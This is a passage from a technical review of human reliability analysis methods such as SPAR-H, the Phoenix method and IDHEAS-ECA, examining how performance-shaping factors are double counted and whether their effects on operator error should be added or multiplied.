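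Groth recognises that data on successes are missing. Incident reports describe little of what went right, so experts would have to supply the probabilities for the error contexts until better data exist. Groth presents the models as illustrations of a method rather than settled findings about the factors. The choice of four contexts is uncertain because a test of how well they fit the correlations would reject them at the usual 5% level, though not at the 1% level that Groth uses.

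Later researchers have kept the hierarchy but sometimes changed the groups. Ekanem (2013), in *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, uses nine groups in which stress, task load and time constraint are separate, whereas Groth's nine-factor version combines the corresponding factors. Multiplying a rating for each of the three would again count a hurried crew's difficulties more than once. Ekanem uses a Bayesian network instead, and Levine, Al-Douri and Groth (2024) build another Bayesian network by combining Ekanem's method with the 2012 hierarchy.

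## Bayesian networks that represent how factors depend on one another

Clear definitions can keep an analyst from rating one circumstance twice, but factors can still affect one another, as when a shortage of time causes stress. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' states.

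### A network of three variables

The simplest network for a hurried crew has three variables: short time, stress and error. One arrow runs from short time to stress, and both of these have arrows to error. With the numbers of the first section's invented example, the three tables are:

| Variable | Direct causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Short time | None | 0.5 |
| Stress | Short time | 0.8 when time is short, 0.2 when it is not |
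| Error | Short time and stress | 0.01 with neither, 0.05 with short time only, 0.02 with stress only, 0.10 with both |

The probability of a complete situation is the product of one entry from each table. For example, short time, stress and an error occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.04. Every other answer comes from adding up such products.

Suppose the analyst knows only that time is short. Stress is then 80% likely, and the error probability is

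0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09.

If the analyst then learns that the operator is stressed, the probability rises only slightly, to 0.10, because the first estimate already reflected that stress was likely. SPAR-H, by contrast, gives an unrated factor a multiplier of 1, so an analyst who rated only time would get 0.05.

The network also works backwards, from an error to its likely causes. Hurried occasions contribute 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 to the overall error rate, and the others contribute 0.5 × 0.012 = 0.006. After an error, the probability that time was short is therefore

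0.045 / (0.045 + 0.006) = 0.88,

compared with 0.5 beforehand. If an investigator then finds that the operator was calm, it falls to 0.56.

The same probabilities would also fit a network whose first arrow runs from stress to short time, as it might if stressed operators worked slowly. Data on how often the two conditions occur together therefore cannot show which direction is right. Both networks give the same answers to the questions above, but they predict different effects from changing a factor. If short time causes stress, training that kept every operator calm would lower the overall error rate from 0.051 to 0.030, because half of all occasions would still be hurried. If stress causes short time, the same training would lower the rate to 0.018, because only a fifth of occasions would be hurried.

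### What belongs in the error table

The answer of 0.09 is correct because the error table contains only the direct effect of short time, a factor of 5. The arrow from short time to stress accounts for the indirect effect, and the two effects together give the total factor of 7.5.

A researcher who put the multiplier of 7.5 from an experiment on time limits in the error table would count the effect of time through stress twice. The entries for short time would become 0.075 without stress and 0.15 with it, and the network's error probability for a hurried operator would be 0.135 instead of 0.09. With the crude multipliers of 7.5 for time and 4.67 for stress, it would be 0.295. All three versions have the correct arrow from time to stress and the correct table for stress, so a network can accurately describe how conditions occur together and still double count their effects.

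### A Bayesian version of SPAR-H

In *Use of Limited Data to Construct Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Groth and Swiler (2013) turned SPAR-H into a Bayesian network. Researchers had already proposed several networks for human reliability, but neither the NRC nor any US commercial nuclear plant used one. Groth and Swiler hoped that one based on a familiar method would be easier to adopt.

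Their network has an arrow from each of the eight factors to error and none between factors. Its error table has a row for every combination of levels, 19,440 in all, which they filled using the SPAR-H formulas for actions. An analyst who rates all eight factors gets almost exactly the answer that SPAR-H would have given. (The one difference is that the network limits any result above 1 to 1.)

The network becomes useful when a rating is missing. If the quality of the interface is unknown and every other factor is nominal, SPAR-H gives a human error probability of 0.001. The network averages over the possible interfaces and gives 0.0033. If the analyst can narrow the interface to nominal or poor, the network gives 0.0025.

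These averages depend on the probability of each level, which came from expert judgements in a 2007 NRC report. Most of the probabilities are areas under a normal curve. Time, for example, has a 68.3% probability of being nominal, which is the area within one standard deviation of the mean. The three levels of training have a probability of one third each. Such figures are based on an assumed distribution, not on counts of how often crews are hurried or poorly trained.

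With no ratings, the network gives an error probability of 0.078, which is 78 times SPAR-H's nominal rate for actions. Procedures contribute most to the increase because, by the experts' figures, they are poor, incomplete or missing in 55% of cases, and their average multiplier is 8.45. The average multipliers of all eight factors multiply to about 380, so the plain product rule would give 0.38. The adjustment formula and the limit of 1 reduce this to 0.078.

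Groth and Swiler suggest that the experts may have been too pessimistic, or that SPAR-H's developers meant the nominal rate to already cover the usual mix of conditions. If the second explanation is right, the network counts ordinary bad conditions twice, once in the nominal rate and once in the factor probabilities. Replacing the experts' figures for training with the age distribution of US electricity workers, as a rough stand-in for experience, lowers the result from 0.078 to 0.057.

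Their test cases show that the network reproduces SPAR-H, but do not compare its estimates with observed errors. A later paper by Groth, Smith and Swiler, *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, addresses how to use simulator results to revise the estimates of existing methods.

### Why an arrow from time to stress changes so little

Groth and Swiler also show how to add an arrow from time to stress, which requires changing only the stress table. The arrow does not correct double counting because the error table can stay as it was.

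For an action with barely adequate time, high stress, and the six other factors at their nominal levels, SPAR-H multiplies the nominal error probability of 0.001 by 10 for time and by 2 for stress, which gives 0.02. The network also gives 0.02, with or without the arrow between time and stress, because the probability of stress no longer matters once the analyst has rated both factors. If the stress came only from the shortage of time, and the multiplier of 10 already includes its effect, the correct probability is 0.01, and both versions of the network overestimate it by a factor of two.

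The arrow has an effect only if the analyst leaves stress unrated. Without the arrow, the network uses the average multiplier for stress, 1.23, and gives an estimate of 0.012. Suppose that 80% of crews with barely adequate time are highly stressed and the rest are calm. With the arrow, the average multiplier rises to 1.8 and the estimate to 0.018. This is an improvement if the multiplier of 10 is a direct effect, but if it is a total effect, the correct estimate is 0.01 and the arrow moves the result further from it.

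Groth and Swiler write that keeping SPAR-H's formula would give "conservative results", and that the alternative is to correct the multipliers for the dependence that the arrows now represent. They also report that SPAR-H's developers considered dependence when choosing the multipliers. To the extent that the multipliers already include dependence, adding arrows would count it twice. Correcting the multipliers requires knowing how much of each one is a direct effect.

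### Arrows from event reports

Everything in the Bayesian SPAR-H came from experts and an existing formula. Groth had earlier tried to derive a network's arrows from data, using the 158 errors and nine factors described in the previous section. Groth and Mosleh published that approach in a journal article in 2012.

Groth drew an arrow between two factors if their correlation was above .3 in absolute value and experts thought one could cause the other. The experts also chose the arrow's direction. Of the 36 pairs of factors, 12 had a large enough correlation, and nine of those received an arrow. Five of the nine arrows lead to "loads and perceptions" from training, team, attitude, machine and complexity. The three correlations that did not receive an arrow, among training, team and complexity, had no obvious causal explanation, and Groth attributed them to a shared error context.

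Some of the arrows may reflect how problems were reported rather than what caused them. Poor organizational culture was associated with fewer machine problems and less complexity. Groth suggests that organizations with a good culture may report such problems more fully, but keeps both arrows.

The tables came from equations that convert correlations and overall frequencies into conditional probabilities. In one of them, attitude is inadequate in 47% of errors by people who lack knowledge and 87% of errors by others. The figures in the ratings are 54% and 80%, so the network exaggerates the difference by about half. This happened because the equations need ordinary correlations, but Groth used tetrachoric ones, which are larger. The table for complexity also implies that complexity was inadequate in 54% of errors, whereas the actual figure in the ratings was 39%.

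The equations cannot handle five causes, so the probabilities in the table for loads and perceptions had to come from another source. The table has 32 combinations of causes, with about five errors in the data for each. Groth gave all 32 the same probability, 0.41, until more data became available. The five arrows therefore have no numerical effect, and the network gives the same workload for simple and complex tasks even though it links complexity to workload.

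The network cannot yet produce an HEP because it lacks probabilities for the error contexts. It is mainly useful for showing what a data-based network would need.

### Arrows from cognitive psychology

The arrows in a Bayesian network can also come from research on how people perceive and decide. Zwirglmaier, Straub and Groth (2017), in *Capturing cognitive causal paths in human reliability analysis with Bayesian network models*, used this research to build a network for failures in which a crew misperceives critical data. They started from IDHEAS, a method the NRC was then developing, which rates three factors for such failures: interface and environment, workload, and training.

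The psychological literature suggested three paths to the failure. A display can be so poor that nobody could read it correctly. High workload, poor priorities or a poor interface can draw attention away from the data. Training and experience can lead operators to see what they expect. The full network includes attention and expectation as variables, although an analyst could hardly observe either.

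Zwirglmaier and colleagues then removed those variables without changing the relations among the rest. For example, removing stress from the three-variable network means averaging over it, which leaves one arrow from short time to error and a table with two entries, 0.09 and 0.012. The smaller network gives exactly the same probabilities for time and error as the larger one, but its factor for short time is now the total effect, 7.5.

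In the full model, the removal produced a direct arrow from the crew's priorities to the failure. IDHEAS treats priorities only as one of the questions for rating training. It has no error probabilities for good and bad priorities, so Zwirglmaier and colleagues assumed an interaction in which high workload does harm only if the crew also fails to prioritize. The literature they used to support the arrow did not quantify its effect.

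The other numbers are also illustrative. Two human reliability specialists and a former submarine reactor operator estimated how often various conditions occur. They mostly agreed, but their estimates of how often a crew receiving critical data has more tasks than usual were 15%, 30% and 100%. Zwirglmaier and colleagues used artificial data to demonstrate how observations could revise the error probabilities. They supported the arrows with psychological research but did not test the resulting probabilities.

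### Tables too large to fill

A Bayesian network can represent any interaction, because its error table has a separate row for each combination of conditions. The provisional expert estimates for misperceived data include one such interaction. With a good interface, the error probability is 0.000013 if workload and training are both favourable, 0.00016 if only workload is high, and 0.00013 if only training is poor. Multiplying the two effects would give 0.0016 for both problems together, but the table records the experts' estimate of 0.0057, which is more than three times as high.

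But the table for error grows very quickly, because it needs a row for every combination of factor levels. Three factors with two levels each need eight rows. Eight factors with three levels each need 3⁸ = 6,561 rows, too many for any expert to judge separately. Arrows between factors add few rows by comparison. If time is the only cause of stress, for example, the table for stress has one row for each level of time.

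Putting summary variables between the factors and the error can shrink the table. If four factors determine one summary, four determine another, and each summary has three levels, the tables need 81 + 81 + 9 = 171 rows. This requires the factors in each group to affect error only through their summary, so the network cannot represent an interaction specific to one factor in the first group and one in the second.

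Experts can also judge a few rows and use a formula to interpolate the rest. Suppose they give a probability of 0.01 with neither short time nor stress and 0.10 with both. The halfway point is 0.055 on the probability scale and 0.032 on the logarithmic scale. The true values for one condition alone are 0.05 and 0.02, so a formula that treats the two conditions alike must be wrong about at least one of them. The choice of scale also determines how the effects combine, although the table was meant to leave that open.

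The Phoenix method shows how a third shortcut works. Its network connects nine factors with two levels each to 19 failure modes, such as reading errors and misinterpreted procedures. Ekanem calculates that the full tables would contain 19,456 probabilities, counting success and failure separately. The "leaky noisy-OR" formula reduces this to ten numbers for each failure mode, or 190 in all. It treats each degraded factor as a separate possible cause of failure, and the crew succeeds only if none of the causes takes effect:

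P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *l*) × (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × …

Here *l*, the leak, covers every cause outside the model, and each *q* is the probability that one degraded factor causes the failure by itself.

For the hurried, stressed operator, a leak of 0.01 and values of 0.0404 for short time and 0.0101 for stress reproduce the probabilities with one condition alone, 0.05 and 0.02. With both conditions, the formula gives

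1 − 0.99 × 0.9596 × 0.9899 = 0.06.

Adding the effects gives the same answer, while multiplying them gives 0.10. For rare errors, noisy-OR amounts to addition. Like multiplication, it fails to capture the danger of two losses that are harmless separately but disastrous together, such as losing both the alarm and its backup indicator.

### Double counting in Phoenix

The choice between adding and multiplying makes a large difference in Phoenix because stress, task load and time constraint are separate factors. For reading errors, Ekanem initially gives failure probabilities of 0.0043 for degraded stress alone, 0.0053 for task load alone and 0.0053 for time constraint alone, with a leak of 0.0008. If an analyst records one shortage of time under all three, noisy-OR gives about 0.016, three times the figure for time constraint alone. The network therefore doesn't prevent double counting, but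 it inflates the result much less than multiplying the three effects, which would give 0.17.

Zwirglmaier and colleagues point out that Phoenix's calculation has no arrows between factors, so learning that time is short does not raise the calculated probability of stress. Its arrows run only from factors to failure modes, and Ekanem based them on a review of cognitive research that the NRC had sponsored. Phoenix can also use networks to link successive actions, which is separate from linking factors. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) develops this use for accident recovery.

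Ekanem took geometric means of probabilities from several sources, including SPAR-H, two other methods, German plant experience and expert estimates. Many of the *q* values are a leak probability times a multiplier borrowed from methods that multiply the effects of factors together. A borrowed multiplier keeps its meaning when only one factor is degraded, but when several are, noisy-OR combines their effects by a rule other than multiplication.

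At first, the model gave a 27% chance of failure with all nine factors nominal. Ekanem therefore divided the leak probabilities for gathering information and making decisions by about 30, so that they add up to SPAR-H's nominal 0.01 for diagnosis. Ekanem also scaled those for actions to SPAR-H's 0.001, and confirmed that the failure probabilities rise when the factors get worse. The noisy-OR formula guarantees this rise, so the check provides little evidence that the probabilities are right.

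### What data on errors can supply

Incident reports alone cannot supply the probabilities in the three-variable network's error table, for the same reason that they could not supply the probability of error in Groth's error contexts. If every probability in the table were ten times smaller, the same proportion of incidents would still involve short time, stress or both.

Estimating the factors' tables from incidents also distorts them. Among the three-variable network's errors, stress is present in 89% of hurried cases and 33% of unhurried ones, compared with 80% and 20% in ordinary work. Time is short in 88% of errors but only half of all occasions. If these shares were used for the factors, the network's overall error rate would be 0.085 instead of 0.051, even with a correct error table. Groth's tables have the same limitation because they all describe conditions among errors.

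Simulator training data include successes too. Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018), in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*, examined an NRC database of crews' performance in simulator training. By July 2017 it held 26,153 records, each of one crew attempting one task, and 209 were rated unsatisfactory. If the records were spread evenly over a table of 6,561 rows, each row would have about four, and about one row in 31 would have an unsatisfactory rating.

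The coverage is poorer than that. Trainers describe the conditions of a task once, for all the crews that attempt it, so the 26,153 records contain at most 2,155 different combinations of conditions. Some combinations do not occur, and others are more common in training than in real operation. For these reasons, Groth and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the overall totals.

The database also has a gap in a second set of factors, which explain a particular crew's difficulties. Trainers record these factors only if the crew performed unsatisfactorily or nearly so. Like incident reports, the database therefore doesn't show whether other crews had the same difficulty and still succeeded.

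Matching the records to a network's variables requires further assumptions. Zwirglmaier and colleagues propose to estimate the probability of each condition by multiplying its usual probability by a factor for every relevant entry in the database, and to cap the result at 1. In their illustration, the probability that a crew has more tasks than usual starts at 0.48. Several simultaneous demands multiply this by 2 and a need for coordination multiplies it by 1.1, which gives 1.06, capped at 1. SPAR-H uses the same arithmetic to estimate the probability of error rather than the probability of a condition. If the two entries describe the same extra work, multiplying both factors counts that work twice.

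Groth and colleagues drafted 15 small networks for failures to detect or notice something. They treated the factors as independent to finish the project on time, and they describe adding arrows between factors as an important next step.

Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, went further and built three networks, for gathering information, making decisions and carrying out actions. Levine based the arrows on psychological research and took the probabilities from the simulator database, expert knowledge and published research, though some still rely on SPAR-H multipliers. Levine also compared the networks with outside evidence, using experts and accounts of past accidents for the arrows, and German operating experience and the US simulator study of nine analysis teams for the probabilities.

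These comparisons are a better test than checking a network against its own formula. But the US study had four crews and five possible failures, so it provides at most 20 outcomes. That many can reveal an estimate that is far off for an easy or a hard task. Researchers would need hundreds of attempts made under both short time and stress to tell whether the combination gives an error rate of 0.06 or 0.10. They would also need to record stress for the crews that succeeded as well as for those that failed.

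## The US nuclear regulator's choice to add factor weights

Even a Bayesian network needs an error rate for each combination of conditions, and where data are missing, that rate has to come from a rule for combining the factors. SPAR-H multiplies the factors' effects, whereas IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, adds most of them.

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) presents a method for the risk assessments that NRC staff use to review licence changes, investigate incidents and judge how serious inspection findings are. Its parent method, IDHEAS-G, grew out of a 2006 memorandum in which, according to the NRC, the agency sought either a single model or guidance on when to use each model. According to a memo by Smith in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, NRC staff have also applied IDHEAS-ECA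 to some of the most risk-significant operator failures in the agency's own plant models.

### From base rate to error probability

IDHEAS-ECA has 20 factors. Three of them set a base rate: how familiar the scenario is, whether the crew has complete and reliable information, and how complex the task is. The analyst looks up an error probability for each, in tables that distinguish five kinds of failure (detection, understanding, decision-making, action, and coordination between teams). The base rate is their probabilistic sum:

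base rate = 1 − (1 − *P*₁) × (1 − *P*₂) × (1 − *P*₃).

This is the chance that at least one of three independent causes produces a failure. When the probabilities are small, it is close to their sum. For example, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 give 0.00997, and their sum is 0.01.

The other 17 factors, such as noise, staffing, procedures and mental fatigue, modify the base rate. Each harmful feature has a weight, which the NRC defines as the error rate with the feature divided by the error rate without it. A weight is therefore a multiplier under another name, but the formula adds the weights' excesses over 1:

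HEP = base rate × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] / recovery factor.

The recovery factor is 1 unless the crew has a particular opportunity to notice and correct the error. With a base rate of 0.01, weights of 5, 2 and 2, and no recovery, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Calculation | HEP |
|---|---|---:|
| Add the weights (IDHEAS-ECA) | 0.01 × (1 + 4 + 1 + 1) | 0.07 |
| Multiply the probability | 0.01 × 5 × 2 × 2 | 0.20 |
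| Multiply the odds | odds of 0.0101 × 20 = 0.202 | 0.17 |

IDHEAS-ECA still multiplies the base rate by the term in brackets. If mental fatigue has a weight of 2, it adds 0.001 to the error rate of a simple task with a base rate of 0.001, and 0.01 to that of a complex task with a base rate of 0.01. The effects of the 17 modifiers add to one another, but they multiply the effects of complexity, unfamiliarity and poor information.

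### Double counting under addition

When an analyst counts one circumstance under two modifiers, adding the weights inflates the estimate less than multiplying them. If one of the weights of 2 in the example duplicates the other, the duplicate raises the estimate from 0.06 to 0.07 (17%) by addition and from 0.10 to 0.20 by multiplication. The error under addition is greater for larger weights. Counting a single weight of 5 twice raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.09 by addition, and to 0.25 by multiplication.

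Adding the weights gives much less protection against double counting when the duplicate involves a base factor. In the NRC's example, a procedure offers several strategies to choose from. The choice counts as task complexity, a base factor, but it also seems to fit one feature of the procedures factor, that the procedure requires judgement. An analyst who rates both, with no other modifiers, multiplies the full procedures weight by a base rate that already includes the difficulty. The NRC advises analysts to assess the base factors first and leave out any modifier that they already cover.

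IDHEAS-ECA gives analysts separate places to account for time pressure and for whether the crew has enough time, which SPAR-H's guidance did not clearly do. One modifier covers both time pressure and stress. To account for whether the crew has enough time, analysts calculate the probability that the action takes longer than the time available, assuming the crew works at a normal pace. If that probability is 0.05 and the probability of an error is 0.07, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.117.

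Favourable conditions have no weights below 1. Good training instead removes a harmful feature such as unfamiliarity. The tables set a minimum error probability for each kind of failure. Crediting the training twice cannot push the estimate below that minimum, but dividing by the recovery factor can. The NRC warns that the base rates and weights come from people who checked their own or each other's work, so an analyst who divides by a recovery factor for ordinary checking credits that checking twice. The guidance gives no reference values for the recovery factor.

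Adding also does not correct for mediation. In the opening section's example, multiplying the total effect of short time (7.5) by that of stress (2) gave an error rate of 0.15 instead of the true 0.10. Adding them gives 0.01 × (1 + 6.5 + 1) = 0.085. This is closer, but only because the overstated weight for time partly offsets the error from adding effects that multiply.

### Older alternatives to a plain product

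The 1983 THERP handbook multiplies most factors but uses a joint table for stress and experience. For step-by-step tasks under the best level of stress, novices and skilled operators have the same error rate, so inexperience alone has a multiplier of 1. Under a heavy task load, the multiplier is 2 for skilled operators and 4 for novices. Adding or multiplying the separate effects would give a heavily loaded novice a multiplier of 2 instead of 4. A joint table can include this interaction, but someone has to set the value in every cell by judgment.

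The Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM) has experts rate a task on each factor and give the factors weights that sum to 1. The weighted sum of the ratings is an index, and

log HEP = *a* × index + *b*,

where *a* and *b* come from at least two tasks whose HEPs are known. Suppose that a task with an index of 80 has an HEP of 0.001 and one with an index of 20 has an HEP of 0.1. Every drop of 30 points then multiplies the HEP by 10. A factor with a weight of 0.3 that falls by 50 points lowers the index by 15 and multiplies the HEP by 3.2, and two such factors multiply it by 10.

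SLIM addresses related factors by requiring an expert to combine two scales if the expert's ratings on them correlate too closely. This can remove an overlap before the ratings enter the formula, but it can also merge distinct conditions that tend to occur together.

In the simpler version of the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), the analyst counts how many of nine working conditions worsen or improve performance. A table converts the counts into one of four "control modes", from strategic to scrambled, and the mode determines the adjustment to the error rate. Rating one circumstance under two conditions raises the count by one, which changes the adjustment only if it moves the crew into another mode. CREAM's rule for adjusting working conditions to match their causes can also raise the count. The more detailed version multiplies the conditions' weights and caps the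 result at 1.

### Experiments on combined conditions

The NRC bases its case for adding factor weights on experiments. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra report in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft of the NRC's data collection, that NRC staff identified over two hundred papers whose authors had varied two or more factors both separately and together. In most of the data, adding the individual weights predicted the combined weight, while multiplying them tended to overestimate it. When the individual weights were large, the combined weight was often smaller than even their sum. The staff also fitted both rules to a small sample of the data and got the same result.

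They found two kinds of exception. The first, called gating, appeared in a small portion of the data, where one factor had an effect only when another was severe. Mental fatigue, for example, did little harm on simple tasks but increased errors on complex ones. Gating mostly involved the three base factors, which gives some support for letting the modifiers multiply the base rate. The second is overload. If a task already takes up nearly all of a person's working memory, adding another task that needs it can cause far more errors than the two would separately.

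Adding factor weights underestimates the chance of human error most dangerously when people are overloaded. IDHEAS-G has an extra factor that lets analysts raise the estimate when factors interact, but IDHEAS-ECA's equation leaves it out.

Xing and colleagues also define "no interaction" loosely in the draft, as a combined weight equal to the sum of the individual weights. Taken literally, this means that two factors with no effect, each with a weight of 1, would together double the error rate. The IDHEAS-ECA formula avoids this by adding only each weight's excess over 1. If any of the staff's comparisons used the literal sum, the additive prediction was too high by 1, and combined effects would have seemed to fall short of it too often.

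Most of the studies that the draft describes individually are reviews. Liu and Liu (2020) used data from 31 papers to directly compare adding the separate effects of factors with multiplying them. The median product was greater than the median combined effect observed in experiments, while the median sum did not differ significantly from it. This is the most relevant published test, but the medians can be close even when some combinations are much worse than the sum.

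Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2018) examined 55 reports on how ability and motivation affect performance. The additive effects accounted for about 91% of the explained variance in job performance, and the interaction for 9%. This split doesn't settle whether the effects add or multiply, because effects that multiply exactly can produce nearly the same one. If the four situations in the opening section, with error rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10, are equally common, additive effects account for 92% of the variance between them and the interaction for 8%, even though short time multiplies errors by 5 whether or not the operator is stressed. Adding the separate effects would put the error rate for short time and stress together at 0.06 instead of 0.10.

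Mount, Barrick and Strauss (1999) found no interaction between ability and conscientiousness in three samples with over a thousand participants. Among the reviews of physical stressors, Hancock and Pierce (1985) found that heat and noise mostly do not interact at the levels common in industry, but warned that the data were limited. Grether (1970) found that combinations of stressors such as noise, temperature and loss of sleep did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Broadbent (1963) reported that the effects of noise and sleeplessness partly cancelled each other. Murray and McCally (1973) rarely saw combined effects larger than the sum, but they counted as "additive" anything from slightly more than the effect of the worst single stressor up to the full sum.

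These results make multiplication hard to defend as a general rule. They are weaker evidence for the particular sums in IDHEAS-ECA, because a control-room analyst is more likely to combine a poor procedure with a poor interface than heat with noise.

One experiment in the draft shows how the better rule can change within a single dataset. Pilots in a centrifuge read aircraft dials under different brightness levels, at two and four times normal gravity. At the brightest level, they misread 7% of the dials under both accelerations. In dimmer light, the stronger acceleration made a difference. The table takes the second-brightest level, where the error rates were 7% and 15%, as the starting point and predicts the errors at four times gravity from there:

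| Brightness (candela per square metre) | Observed at 2 g | Observed at 4 g | Adding | Multiplying | Multiplying odds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 45% | 28% | 43% | 37% |
| 0.015 | 50% | 63% | 58% | 107% | 70% |

At a brightness of 0.15, multiplying is nearly right and adding is 17 points too low. In the dimmest light, adding comes closest and multiplying gives an impossible answer. If the brightest level is the starting point instead, both rules predict that acceleration never matters, and both are wrong in all the other rows. Xing and colleagues use this experiment only to demonstrate how they record data, and their entry doesn't give the number of readings.

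### How a ceiling makes effects look additive

The last row of the table reflects the 100% limit on error rates. Pilots who already misread half the dials can at most double their errors, so a second harmful condition has little room to raise the rate. Multiplicative effects can look additive near that limit.

In an invented example, two conditions each multiply the odds of an error by 4, whatever the task. One researcher tests them on a difficult task and another on a routine one:

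| | Difficult task | Routine task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither condition | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| One condition | 0.50 | 0.0040 |
| Both conditions, true rate | 0.80 | 0.0158 |
| Both, predicted by adding | 0.80 | 0.0070 |
| Both, predicted by multiplying | 1.25 | 0.0159 |

Adding the weights fits the difficult task perfectly. On the routine task, adding them gives less than half the true rate and multiplying them is almost exact, although the conditions work the same way in both tasks.

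The ceiling also shrinks the weights. Each condition has a weight of 2.5 on the difficult task and 4 on the routine one. An analyst who adds the weights of 2.5 from the first experiment to estimate the rate for the routine task gets 0.001 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 0.004, about a quarter of the true rate.

The IDHEAS-DATA draft gives some reason to worry about this. Experienced technicians misread meters on 4% to 14% of attempts, and pilots' errors in repeating radio messages rose from 4% to over 50% as the messages grew longer. Large weights also tend to combine to less than their sum, as one would expect near a ceiling. But for detection and action, the lowest error rates in the data are between 0.01% and 0.1%.

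None of this shows that the effects on rare errors multiply. If conditions cause failures in separate ways, as the noisy-OR formula assumes, their effects on rare errors almost exactly add. To find out whether the effects add or multiply, researchers would have to compare the rules on tasks that people seldom get wrong, or at least include the odds rule among those they fit to the existing data. Rare errors are hard to study because, at an error rate of 0.001, it takes 10,000 attempts under ordinary conditions to observe about ten.

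The NRC released the final data collection, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January 2025, and a companion on verifying it, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025), in July. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, accept the additive rule and study the uncertainty in its inputs. They generated 21 rows of artificial data that imitate the structure of IDHEAS-DATA. In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. The ratio could reach 5 to 10 where a factor level had fewer than three data entries, and severe levels tended to have the fewest. In the example with weights of 5, 2 and 2, multiplying the weights instead of adding them changes the HEP by a factor of 2.9. The choice of rule, which their analysis does not cover, can therefore matter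 as much as the uncertainty they measured.

### The review of IDHEAS-ECA's equation

The NRC commissioned Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the basis for IDHEAS-ECA's equation. Baweja and colleagues reviewed older methods and conducted the eight interviews in which developers mostly described multiplication as a convention.

Individual developers gave more varied answers about how factors combine. A SPAR-H developer thought multiplying was a good way to account for factors that interact or offset one another. A HEART developer had seen no evidence that the combined effect of factors exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and some evidence that noise offsets a lack of sleep. HEART multiplies anyway because that was simple and intuitive. A developer of its nuclear version, which uses the same formula, had seen several factors together have a greater effect than adding them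 would predict. SLIM's developer had tried non-linear models and found that they predicted no better than linear ones. Another developer, whose method relied on expert panels to judge whole combinations, thought the effects were neither strictly additive nor strictly multiplicative.

The interviewees also meant different things by independence, so the seven who rejected it and the one who defended it were not all answering the same question. The defender, from HEART, argued that factors do not seem to combine to more than their sum, which is a claim about interaction on the probability scale. Others spoke of factors that cause, worsen or compensate for one another.

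Baweja and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the interviews that the factors interrelate and "thus, a multiplicative form might be appropriate". This does not follow, because how often conditions occur together does not determine how their effects combine (see the opening section).

Even if factors do change one another's effects, multiplying is only one alternative to adding. When noise offsets sleepiness, the combined effect is smaller than the sum, so multiplying moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The effect may be greater than the product when two tasks overload working memory.

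Road engineers associate multiplication with the opposite assumption. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Multiplicative Method*, guidance on combining safety treatments, lets engineers multiply the treatments' effects on crashes only if they presume that the effects are independent and do not overlap. Otherwise the product may be too high or too low. This view is also closer to the truth for performance-shaping factors, because a product of separately measured effects is less trustworthy when factors overlap or one acts through another.

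### Additive estimates above one

Adding weights makes impossible probabilities less likely but does not prevent them. In an appendix to the review, Baweja and colleagues took the three most severe modifiers for each kind of failure and varied the base rate, which gave 3,671 scenarios for each:

| Kind of failure | Scenarios with an HEP above 1 | Highest HEP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 20% | 18.7 |
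| Understanding | 86% | 48.0 |
| Decision-making | 80% | 26.1 |
| Action | 28% | 19.9 |
| Coordination between teams | 2% | 1.8 |

The review's main text instead says that about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios have an HEP above 1. The upper figure resembles the highest HEP, 47.96, and may be a misreading of it. The scenarios are deliberately extreme, so the percentages do not estimate how often analysts will get an HEP above 1 in practice.

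Baweja and colleagues recommend an S-shaped transformation that keeps the scenarios in the same order, brings every result below 1 and leaves the base rate unchanged when there are no modifiers. This would avoid the jumps that SPAR-H's adjustment creates. Like that adjustment, though, it acts on the total, so it treats two weights the same way whether or not they describe the same circumstance. Effects would also no longer add when the error rate is high, where most experiments have found that they add.

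### The review and its cover memo

In their November 2023 review, Baweja and colleagues write that papers on the question seem to favour addition, but that nobody has a definitive answer and more experiments are needed. They found no support in the interviews or in other methods for dividing the factors into base factors and modifiers, although they do not rule it out.

The NRC published the review with an April 2024 memo that was firmer than the review. Araguas (2024), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-04*, writes that the laboratory concluded that the older methods follow a legacy practice and lack a sound technical basis, whereas a few meta-studies and data analyses supported IDHEAS-ECA's model. The remark about legacy practice fairly describes the interviews. But the absence of a good argument for multiplying factor weights is not evidence for adding them, and the meta-studies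 do not test the division between base factors and modifiers. Araguas names that division as one of the two differences under review but leaves out that the laboratory found no support for it, and also omits the call for more data.

The experiments that Baweja and colleagues propose would vary three factors at a time, an idea from one of the interviews. With two levels per factor, there are eight combinations. With the earlier base rate of 0.01 and weights of 5, 2 and 2, 200 attempts under all three harmful conditions would produce about 14 errors if the effects add, 34 if they multiply the odds and 40 if they multiply the probability. That is enough to distinguish adding from either kind of multiplication if the researchers have already measured the base rate and the separate weights well. Distinguishing the two kinds of multiplication would take well over a thousand attempts.

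## Successive operator actions: counting stress in both the rating and the dependence

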